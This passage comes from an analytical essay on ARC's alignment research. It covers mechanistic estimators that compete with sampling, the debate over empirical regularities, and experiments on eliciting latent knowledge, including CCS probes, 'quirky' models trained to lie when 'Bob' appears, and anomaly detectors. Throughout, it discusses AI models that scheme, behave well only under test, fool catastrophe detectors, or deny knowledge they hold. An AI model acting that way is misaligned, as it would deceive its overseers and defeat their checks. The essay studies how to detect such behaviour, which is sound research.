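The remaining error arises because the difference of two such numbers doesn't closely follow a bell curve. In a network 256 neurons wide, each neuron adds up 256 numbers, so its input is usually much closer to a bell curve. Third-order and higher cumulants correct for part of the error that is left.

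Wu and colleagues needed two further adjustments. The covariance between two different neurons usually shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's own variance doesn't, so an approximation accurate enough for the covariances can leave an error in the variances that persists as width grows. The first adjustment approximates powers of the activation function as well as the function itself, which improves the estimates of cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. The second, needed only when K is odd, tracks one extra number, the sum of certain cumulants of order K + 1. With K = 1, this is the sum of all the neurons' variances. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width, as their theory predicted.

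### Results on random networks

For networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their fastest algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided ε is small enough. At a width of 256, this suggests the algorithm would be a few hundred times faster, ignoring constant factors that may be large. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they tested ReLU experimentally.

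| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Best algorithms compared with sampling for the same amount of computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

The researchers compared the estimates with averages over about 17 billion samples and measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. Their current program spends most of its running time on minor operations that barely affect this count, so the advantage is smaller when measured in seconds.

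The method did especially well on rare events. For networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, using a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples. With that budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. Their algorithm had a relative error under 30 per cent even at probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and beat every rival method until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower.

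Other researchers had already propagated averages and covariances through networks. Wu and colleagues extended the approach to cumulants of any order and proved how quickly the error shrinks for random networks.

### Random products and trained networks

ARC has also solved some problems in which the quantity is an average of a product of random functions. The first was to estimate how often a random direction in n-dimensional space lies on the positive side of every one of k randomly placed planes. For each plane, a function equals 1 on the positive side and 0 on the other, so the product of all k functions is 1 exactly when the direction passes every test. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one function at a time and replaces the result with the best polynomial of low degree. Its squared error is lower than that of 1/ε² samples, and its running time is proportional to

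k × (log 1/ε)² / ε²,

compared with kn/ε² for sampling. The approach also works for the chance that random inputs satisfy a random logical formula, and for the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant, of a random matrix of ones and minus ones.

In all these cases the advice is empty, because a random network has no hidden design to describe and the estimator needs only the weights. The part of the principle about explanations therefore remains mostly untested.

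ARC first made a serious attempt at that part with a network that has one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains the second. Cumulant propagation may fail here because training can make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead uses advice that lists the coefficients of a polynomial approximation to the network, which let it write each cumulant of the output as an infinite sum. In 2025 ARC reported, without giving error figures, that it could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. It was still looking for a method that works when the layer is merely large.

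Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates' guarantees no longer apply once the weights stop being random. Nobody has the kind of estimator ARC wants for trained networks in general. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which it must find structure and turn it into advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

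### AlgZoo

In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, as test cases. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence (Hilton, 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*). The largest model that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had put a lot of effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

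Hilton proposes that an explanation of a model is good enough if it leads to an estimate of the model's loss, made without sampling, that is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. This standard doesn't depend on whether anyone feels they understand the model, and he calls it surprisingly difficult to meet. Christiano said in 2026 that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as the model ARC failed to explain, so most of the work would remain even after that milestone.

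### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC invited outsiders to improve on its estimators for random networks. The contest, run with the company AIcrowd, offers at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants receive the weights of a random ReLU network and a fixed computing budget, and must predict the average output of the network's neurons. According to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, they may use sampling, analysis of the weights or a mixture.

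The first phase after the warm-up used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as depth grows. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the methods' squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. With K = 3, this limit is 512 times higher for 32 layers than for 4 at the same width.

*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by a pseudonymous entrant (skibidi toilet, 2026), describes the scoring. The score is the squared error in the final layer multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, and lower is better. The budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations is enough for about 65,000 runs of the network. Using half as many random samples doubles the expected squared error but halves the fraction of the budget used. Plain sampling therefore gets roughly the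 same score at any sample size, and entrants need a better method to improve on it.

The entry uses the fact that doubling the input of a ReLU network without added constants doubles its output. The network's average output over bell-curve inputs is therefore the average length of an input, about 16 in 256 dimensions, times the average output over inputs of length 1. The entrant estimates the average over inputs of length 1 by *cubature*, which replaces an integral with a weighted average of the function's values at chosen points. "Near-optimal" is the entrant's own claim.

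Apart from using one fact about the architecture, this entry is more like well-organised sampling than an explanation of the weights. The rules allow such methods, so a winning score could show that plain sampling can be beaten and still not support ARC's principle. It could also set a harder standard for mechanistic methods to match.

### Will small probabilities drown in the error?

In the third post of his series on ARC's plans, David Matolcsi objected that the probabilities ARC cares about are so tiny that they would drown in the estimation error. The principle's own guarantee shows how this could happen. For an event of small probability p, the variance is close to p, so matching m samples permits a typical error of

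√(p/m).

If p is one in a trillion and m is a million, this is one in a billion, which is a thousand times p. An estimator could satisfy the principle and still fail to distinguish a model that never causes a catastrophe from one that does so once in a trillion inputs. Training the model to lower the estimate might then mostly change the estimator's error.

ARC therefore needs estimators that do much better than the principle requires. It argues that structure makes this possible. If a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, we can estimate each from about a million samples and, provided they are independent, multiply the results to get 10⁻¹⁸. A hidden connection that makes all three hold together once in a trillion inputs would make this estimate a million times too low. The experiments on random networks partly answer Matolcsi's objection, since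 the method was accurate at probabilities well below the point where sampling fails. But random networks, by design, contain no such hidden connections, and deceptive alignment would be one.

### The strongest case for progress

This change easily passes the test of new content. The principle applies to every architecture, and Wu and colleagues draw the bold conclusion that one could estimate a chess program's win rate against another well without having them play. The principle would be hard to refute outright, because a critic would have to show that no suitable estimator exists, and "mechanistic" still has no exact definition. Particular cases are much easier to check, because we can test whether a given estimator matches sampling.

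It is also the first of ARC's changes to do well on the second test, whether anything has supported its claims. ARC has both a proof and measurements for random networks, and the theory correctly predicted how the error would shrink with width and what would happen without the two adjustments. But ARC itself chose the problem, one with no structure to explain. The results confirm that deduction can beat sampling in some networks, but not yet that trained networks have explanations anyone can find and use.

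The change also follows from ARC's guiding idea that all computational phenomena have good explanations. If they do, an estimator given the explanation should not need samples to reach its conclusions. The main technique also comes from ARC's 2022 paper, so the success is related to ARC's earlier work and can fairly count towards its record.

Its connection to ELK is weaker. The plan in *Competing with sampling* assumes a catastrophe detector, a program that classifies each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Even a perfect estimator would only give the probability that the detector raises an alarm, so an AI that fools the detector would still get a low estimate. In the SmartVault, the estimator could give the probability that the camera shows an empty pedestal, but the owner wants to know whether the diamond is gone. ARC recognises this problem and hopes to solve it by adding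 an anomaly detector and training the model so that neither detector raises an alarm, but it has mostly set this part of the plan aside.

The advice is the closest link to the 2021 problem. Winer hopes that whenever a model learns a fact in training, the explaining algorithm will add it to the advice. If the model learns that a chemical improves refrigerators but damages the ozone layer, the estimator could take the damage into account even if nobody knew about it. He agrees that this could very loosely be described as training a second model that people know to be honest. Such an estimator would use the model's hidden knowledge, as the reporter was meant to. But it would answer only questions that someone had already defined mathematically. Defining "Is the diamond in the room?" in this way requires the translation between the model's concepts and human ones that ARC was looking for in 2021.

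## Facts that have no explanation inside the network

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* points out that a network with random weights needs no explanation, because it has learned nothing. A trained language model has learned a great deal, some of it arbitrary. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, built the first post of his critical series around this example.

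The words "Barack" and "Obama" go together for a reason. Americans elected a man of that name in 2008, partly because of the economy, which depended on the previous government's decisions, and the chain of causes continues back to the Big Bang. But none of that history is inside GPT-2, which only learned the pairing from its training text. Matolcsi calls such a fact an *empirical regularity* and thinks nobody can or should explain it any further.

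ARC had hoped to find an adequate explanation for whatever a network does, so it needed an exception for facts like this one. Matolcsi asked what else the exception would cover. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it is tested. If its developers can treat that good behaviour as just another regularity from the training data, they don't have to explain it, and a model that is only pretending passes. He knew of no rule that would exempt the "Obama" fact but not good behaviour.

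At ARC he had noticed that people often put off the hardest questions until someone solved the problem of empirical regularities, and he came to think the project was most likely to fail on that problem. ARC publicised his posts on its blog, although they are mostly about obstacles to its plans.

### Spending effort on the right facts

When Matolcsi left, ARC planned to have a program build up an explanation while the network trained, using a limited share of the training computation. A loss function would measure the quality of the explanation, so the program would start with whatever was most important and easiest to explain. ARC did not plan to draw a sharp line between facts that need explaining and facts that don't, but hoped that the program would cover everything that could hide deception before it used up its share of the computation.

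The loss function therefore has to give the program no credit for explaining why "Obama" follows "Barack". But if the AI behaves nicely in tests because it wants power and reasons that looking nice is a good way to get it, the loss function has to reward the program for breaking the behavior down into those two parts. Matolcsi called this problem *capacity allocation* and saw no good plan to solve it.

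He gave the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth. It uses both facts but has no theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them. But if the loss function rewards that improvement, the program may use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned. This could take far more compute than training the model did, and the program might never get to the parts that matter for deception.

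Explaining only the model's reasoning, and not its picture of the world, would not solve this. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could separate the two, and he expected an AI's psychology, like a person's, to be full of facts that the AI can't explain. Another option was to explain only what the AI understands, but he worried that this treats the AI too much like a person. He also couldn't see what it would mean for the tiny networks that ARC was studying, which only find the second-largest number in a list.

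ARC also considered working backwards from catastrophes. Suppose a weaker but trustworthy model, given a lot of time to think, can reliably judge whether a stronger model's action would be catastrophic. ARC could treat the two models as one network and explain why that network almost never returns the verdict "catastrophic". It would then concentrate on the parts of the stronger model that affect the verdict. Matolcsi agreed that this might make the problem easier in theory, but ARC had no plan for tracing the verdict back through the judging model.

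One reply under his post argued that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. A network doesn't have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on. Gradient descent compresses those facts into a rule but memorises "Barack Obama", without explicit instructions to do either, because both reduce the loss. If the search for explanations ran parallel to training, it might treat as basic only the facts that are basic in the network. A deceptive model's good behaviour would not be basic, because it follows from the model's decision to deceive.

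This shows that allocating effort is not always hopeless, but the search for explanations is harder. Gradient descent only has to find a fairly simple model that performs well, and that model may still be a schemer. The explanation search has to explain scheming even when doing so neither improves performance nor makes anything simpler, without putting effort into the many other facts that are just as irrelevant to performance.

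### Tools, goals and early training

A model that solves problems with a Python interpreter succeeds partly because the interpreter works. An explanation drawn from the model's weights can't contain everything about the interpreter, let alone everything about the internet or the people the model talks to. ARC concluded that the explanation should contain as much information about them as the model does. Matolcsi replied that it was then unclear what ARC was explaining. The model's beliefs about its tools might show why it expects to succeed, but ARC wanted to explain why it actually succeeds.

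He had a related worry about explanations that appeal to someone's goals, which he called *teleological*. He expects to find food in a shop in the morning because the shop has competent staff whose job is to stack the shelves, even though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. In a world full of people and AI systems pursuing goals, this kind of explanation is often the only concise one.

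In the SmartVault, however, an explanation like this could make the approach fail, because "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent, so they will show one" is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job. Some steps of this kind seem unavoidable, and Matolcsi never learned how many ARC could safely allow.

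He also worried about the timing of the work. Language models spend most of their training learning to predict the next word, long before anyone trains them for a specific task such as guarding a vault. The search for explanations would have to start during that early stage and find ones general enough to adapt to any later task. If a company only kept retraining a base model from 2024, ARC would be too late to follow that model's early training and might have to ask the company to start again from scratch.

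### Hilton's concession

Jacob Hilton of ARC replied in 2025 that his case for the research didn't depend on the full plan. He thought that if ARC could convincingly apply a formal theory of heuristic arguments to neural networks, the theory would very probably be useful for something. But he named the "minefield of empirical regularities" as one of the objections that worried him most.

Matolcsi answered that the more modest goal would run into the same problem. ARC might avoid it by explaining networks one at a time on purely algorithmic tasks, but that didn't excite him much. He asked Hilton for an example of a goal that avoided the problem and still had many uses.

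After discussing it with others, Hilton wrote that Matolcsi was basically right. Any model realistic enough to raise alignment problems will have learned from real data. The only exception they found was estimating the probability of a mathematically defined catastrophe on mathematically defined inputs, and Hilton didn't find it compelling. Restricting the method to such cases would limit its value, and it was unclear whether even these catastrophes could be explained without empirical regularities.

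We can define realistic inputs mathematically by having a second neural network generate them from random numbers. But that network has to learn from real data what realistic inputs look like, so its behaviour would also depend on empirical regularities.

Hilton accepted the objection but had no answer to it. He still thought it would be easier to define explanations first and deal with empirical regularities afterwards, though he now saw some value in working on both at once.

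### Christiano's answer

Christiano replied under the same post in 2026, after ARC had reoriented its research around outperforming sampling. He began by withdrawing part of the exemption. When Matolcsi wrote, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts too, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. Christiano called this scary for the reason Matolcsi had given, that if the value of a queen needs no explanation, it is hard to insist that the model's honesty needs one.

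ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. The rules of chess and the weights of two chess networks determine how often each will beat the other. An estimator should therefore be able to work out how much losing a queen reduces a network's chance of winning, more accurately than playing many games would. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano adds that the explanation should help people find positions that violate the assumptions behind the network's play. If the network sometimes doesn't try to win, the estimator should give it a lower chance of winning those games, even though the word "trying" would never appear in the output. He expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model.

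ARC now allows brute facts only where data come from an unknown source, such as human writing. It wants to learn facts about the training data, take them for granted, and derive the network's behaviour from them. For example, ARC can take for granted that people write "Obama" after "Barack", but it has to derive from the weights that GPT-2 does the same, because that is a fact about a computation.

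| Fact | ARC's view when Matolcsi wrote | ARC's view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People write "Obama" after "Barack" | Brute fact | Brute fact about the data |
| A queen is worth nine pawns | Possibly a brute fact | Needs an explanation |
| The model behaves nicely when asked | Needs an explanation, but no clear rule separates it from a brute fact | Needs an explanation, because it is a fact about the model |

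Someone could still get round this rule by claiming that the data happen to consist only of cases in which this particular model behaves nicely. Christiano answers that ARC prefers simple facts. Stating that claim would require describing the whole model, so the claim is about as complicated as the model. The link between "Barack" and "Obama", by contrast, takes up only a tiny part of a model's parameters. If the data pair each number with the output of a random function, the pairs have no simpler description and remain brute facts. But a model capable of deception has machinery for planning, memory and inference, and he thinks much simpler facts about the data will explain what that machinery does.

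His answer to the problem of allocating effort relies on the matching sampling principle, whose estimators take a limit on computation and some advice as inputs. ARC used to imagine a separate argument for each quantity it wanted to estimate. It would now learn a single explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network itself, which should help with any typical question. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need up to another n bits of advice. The explanation leaves out details with no structure, and the estimator handles them by running longer on the question.

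The program then no longer has to decide whether scheming is more important than chess openings, because it is supposed to record all the structure the network has learned. ARC still has to choose which facts about the outside world to include, and would like to include roughly those the AI knows. Christiano reasons that the AI learns by reducing its loss, so anyone who learned enough about the environment to predict that loss would have learned at least everything the AI could have. On this approach, the falling apples and the orbiting Moon could remain two separate facts about the data.

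Tools get the same treatment, so "when the model types an expression into the calculator, it gets the right result" becomes a learned fact about the environment. The explanation can then use the fact that the calculator works, not just the model's belief that it does. This answers Matolcsi's question about what ARC is explaining.

In his reply about goals, Christiano mostly concedes the problem. He agrees that if an AI builds another AI, nobody, including the AI that built it, can be sure the new one is aligned. ARC can only offer AI researchers the same methods it offers human ones. He gives no rule for how far an explanation may rely on the goals of the people an AI hires.

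### Sampling nature but not the model

ARC does not allow its mechanistic estimators to rely on the assumption that a model's untested behaviour resembles its tested behaviour. With real data, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because nobody can work out from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. ARC's Michael Winer justifies treating data differently from models on the grounds that gradient descent has heavily optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in that way.

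He allows one exception, for data that somebody may have poisoned. Text written by other AI models might be another, since training has optimised those models too.

Learning from samples of the data can even be more efficient than running all those samples through the model. Winer considers inputs that follow a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 1, and the model squares its input. The correct average output is then 1² + 1 = 2. If we square T sampled inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is 6/T. If we instead use the samples only to estimate the mean, then square that estimate and add 1, the error is about 4/T. With 100 samples, the error falls from 0.06 to about 0.04.

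Real inputs don't follow a bell curve with one unknown number, and Winer writes that ARC has spent "very little time" on the problems this raises. He thinks that ARC didn't know how to approach them until recently, and that they are now a series of limited technical questions it hasn't got round to.

### A bolder claim

Christiano's answer passes the test of new content because it rules out more than ARC's earlier position did. In early 2025, if ARC had failed to explain why a chess network values its queen, it could have called the value an empirical regularity. Christiano writes that ARC will no longer have this excuse. In Lakatos's terms, this is the opposite of exception-barring, since the claim now covers cases that ARC was prepared to leave out.

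Regularities that nobody can explain are therefore a bigger problem for ARC. Matolcsi had already pointed to one in mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. If we treat the pairs of rows as independent, the expected number of 100-by-100 examples is less than 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰, yet mathematicians know how to build one. Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for why there should be one of every such size. He found it awkward for an alignment plan to depend on the belief that either such an argument exists or the conjecture is false. A similar regularity inside a network would now count directly against ARC.

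The change also follows from ARC's guiding idea that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The exemption for logical facts fitted poorly with that idea, so withdrawing it makes the programme more consistent.

But nothing has confirmed the new claim yet. It depends on explaining trained networks, and ARC's successes so far are mostly with random ones. Christiano writes under *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He leaves real-world data to "phase 2" and says one of ARC's remaining goals is to separate what a model learned about its environment from how it computes. He also acknowledges that the new position makes the plan look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. This is a reasonable order of work, but it means his answer to Matolcsi relies on a method that doesn't exist yet.

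Matolcsi and Christiano largely agree on what would count as evidence. Matolcsi wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a single method that could explain several small networks performing different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for realistic cases. Christiano chose the AlgZoo networks, which perform several such tasks, as his milestone.

ARC failed on the 432-parameter network, but one commenter claimed to have calculated its exact accuracy from its weights. The commenter had not made the code public. Even if the result were confirmed, it would not test the "Barack Obama" problem, because the inputs to these networks follow a known mathematical distribution.

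## Experiments on latent knowledge in language models

ARC can't yet explain even small trained networks, but since 2022 other researchers have tried to read knowledge out of language models without first explaining how the models work. They work with *activations*, the numbers a model computes in each layer as it processes a text. They usually train a *probe*, a small classifier, to answer one kind of question from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. The probe corresponds to ARC's reporter and the language model to its predictor, so these experiments can test predictions made in the builder–breaker game.

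### Truth as consistency

A probe that learns from human labels may also learn human mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore used no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), has four steps.

1. Turn each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
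2. Record the model's activations for both texts. Subtract the average for all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This should remove the uninteresting difference between them, which is the last word.
3. Use a probe to turn the activations into probabilities that each text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

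(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared difference penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the minimum penalises uncertain answers. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If a probe always answers 0.5, its probabilities add up to 1 but its loss is 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions with two possible answers. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of those questions.

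| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, then correcting its bias towards one answer | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with correct labels | 83.7% |

CCS beat the better prompting method by four percentage points. The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "yes", so Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

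They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent when they asked it directly, while CCS was still 83.8 per cent accurate. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because most other models were robust to the false examples. Correct examples also had a similar effect, so the extra text may simply have confused UnifiedQA.

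CCS resembles the 2021 report's penalty on inconsistent answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could escape that penalty, and CCS should be even easier to satisfy because it checks only one kind of consistency.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss is very easy to minimize. The team was mostly from Google DeepMind, and two of its members, Vikrant Varma and Rohin Shah, had earlier proposed ELK strategies. A probe can track any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, by setting p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if the question has the property, and the other way round if it doesn't. The probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero. Zero loss therefore doesn't show that the probe has found truth.

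The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, 50 per cent, and in many runs the probe identified the added word perfectly.

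In another version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, and included a randomly chosen opinion of hers about each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt gave examples in which Alice classified texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes repeated her wrong answer on new texts about companies but stayed accurate on other topics.

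A probe that reports what Alice thinks looks like ARC's human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues note that when the prompt states her opinion, the probe may only be detecting whether two words match. They also looked for probes that had learned mistaken political beliefs and could not demonstrate any. The experiments are consistent with the forecast of a reporter that imitates belief, but they don't show that one appeared.

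The banana probe is a cruder failure than anything in ARC's rounds. The breaker had assumed a reporter good enough to match people on every question they could check, but this one couldn't even classify film reviews. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two texts and then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge. Lakatos's lemma-incorporation brings this kind of hidden assumption to light, and this one was found without a worst-case argument.

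Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency checks to run into a problem closer to ARC's. A model benefits from representing what many groups of people believe when it predicts internet text, and each group's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge. This also changes ARC's comparison of the resources each reporter needs, in which the human simulator has to contain its own model of what people believe. If the language model already contains such a model, a very small probe could read the human simulator's answer from it.

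### Models that lie for Bob

CCS had not been tested on a model that reliably gave false answers to questions it could have answered correctly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on twelve sets of questions, so that each model answered correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In the addition questions, for example, the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high when "Bob" appeared, so they would reject 14 + 23 = 37 and accept 14 + 23 = 47.

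The main test closely follows ARC's baseline strategy. The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to report either, and only Bob's questions show which it has learned. ARC's training examples are ambiguous in the same way, because they fit both the direct translator and the human simulator.

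Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53 on average, and one trained with correct labels on Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap:

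(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76.

The paper gives 75 per cent, from unrounded figures. When the questions were not restricted by difficulty, the best method recovered 89 per cent.

| Probe | Share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | 75% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

Training CCS on everything made it much worse, although this should have been its advantage because it needs no labels. It was also fragile. On Mistral 7B, one of the models, varying the wording of the questions reduced the share that CCS recovered from 67 per cent to zero, while the share for the best probe with labels fell only from 87 to 83 per cent.

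These results favour the baseline that ARC rejected in the first round of its game. A probe trained on easy cases that people had labelled mostly gave true answers in hard cases, although the model itself was giving false ones. Probes that read activations in the middle layers tended to give true answers, but those in later layers sometimes copied the model's false output.

ARC's analysis does not rule this out. These models had at most 12 billion parameters and already represented the true answers in a form that a linear probe could read. They may not have reached the point at which translation becomes harder than simulating people. The trend with size fits ARC's analysis less well, because the probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. If translation were already becoming harder, we would expect them to recover less.

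The set-up also made the probes' task easier. The models had learned the facts before the researchers taught them Bob's errors, and most of that training changed the weights only slightly. When the researchers retrained all the weights, the best method's share fell from 76 to 69 per cent on the models they compared. They also had to use questions with known answers to score the probes. None of Bob's habits comes close to a full model of what a human overseer would believe.

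### What a good average leaves open

ARC presented its report as part of a plan for "solving alignment in the worst case", so a good average result on eight existing models can't refute an objection about predictors nobody has built yet.

A good average may not be enough for a single model either, because a planner searches for plans that pass its checks. Suppose the SmartVault's planner evaluates a million plans. One protects the diamond, 10,000 hide its theft, and the rest visibly fail. A reporter that detects 99.9 per cent of the hidden thefts misses ten of them. The planner discards every plan that looks bad or gets a bad report, which leaves eleven, and ten of those lose the diamond. Mallen and colleagues didn't test their probes against such a search.

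### Anomaly detectors

Mallen and colleagues also used the quirky models to try Christiano's idea of flagging outputs that arise by an unusual mechanism. They recorded the scores of the probes in every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case lay from the average of those scores, allowing for how much the scores normally vary. The best of these detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without using any examples of Bob's behaviour.

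Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that every normal prompt in this test contained "Alice", so a detector could do well just by flagging prompts without that name. They replaced the two names with 16 that called for correct answers and 16 that called for errors. The trusted examples used only four of the names, and the test used others. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, detection got worse or stayed the same on every set of questions but one.

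Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on two models. Some detectors could learn from the unlabelled test cases as well as trusted examples, as a company might if it collected suspicious cases over time. Others had only trusted examples to learn from, which is closer to the SmartVault, where the alarm has to work the first time a thief succeeds.

| Best average AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
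|---|---|---|
| Detector also learns from unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Detector learns only from trusted cases | 0.852 | 0.762 |

Results varied widely around these averages. On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect for both models. On Llama's other questions, many did little better than chance. For some of these questions, Llama had not properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for questions about city populations and review sentiment, and the best detectors still reached only 0.58 and 0.74 respectively.

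The new names are a small version of ARC's problem with glider guns, which a detector flags merely because they are new. The experiments otherwise test ARC's plan only loosely, because the detectors look for statistical outliers, whereas ARC wanted to check each case against an explanation. The closest they came to an explanation was *attribution patching*, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if someone altered one of its internal parts. EleutherAI reported that the mechanistic detectors, which were based on it, did not consistently beat simpler methods. Johnston and colleagues found that combining them with detectors that read activations didn't help either. They concluded that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but not yet when the stakes are high.

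### Newer models, older problems

More recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether looking inside a model helps. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. An auditor then tried to guess the secret using various techniques, some of which read the model's activations. In all three settings, the best technique needed no access to activations. The researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and let the model continue it, which often revealed the secret.

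This is useful for finding secrets that a model can already put into words. But in ELK's hard case, the predictor's knowledge may never have been connected to human language. If so, there is no reason to expect an honest continuation, whatever the opening words are.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative recent test, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared CCS with probes trained on an easy task, with prompting methods and with several combinations, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The easy task was judging statements about which of two numbers is larger, so this part of the study again resembles ARC's baseline. They made the harder tasks difficult in three ways.

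- *Distracting features.* The data contained some prominent feature other than truth. On statements about politics, most methods picked out political leaning instead of accuracy, although the prompt clearly asked for accuracy.
- *Unbalanced examples.* Real threats are rare, so the researchers trained some methods on sequences of computer commands of which 99 or 100 per cent were safe. The methods without labels did badly even when half of the examples were malicious, partly because they responded to features such as length, and often did worse on the unbalanced sets.
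- *Questions without a factual answer.* The researchers mixed school mathematics with political value judgements, on which a good method should be uncertain. Many methods were at least as confident about the politics. One prompting method ended up marking every liberal answer as correct.

Combining CCS with training on easy questions sometimes helped, as did averaging many probes, but no technique was reliable on all three problems. The results on distracting features match what Farquhar and colleagues found, but in newer models and with more natural data. Probes trained on easy questions had seemed to work well on quirky models, and their failures here are a reason to be cautious about that success.

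Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed, since people most need such methods where they have no correct answers to check against. ARC's first counterexample, in which both reporters get identical training scores, has the same problem. The builder–breaker game led to a good forecast here, though the researchers did not test models that deliberately interfere with the probe.

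### Which experiments needed the ELK report?

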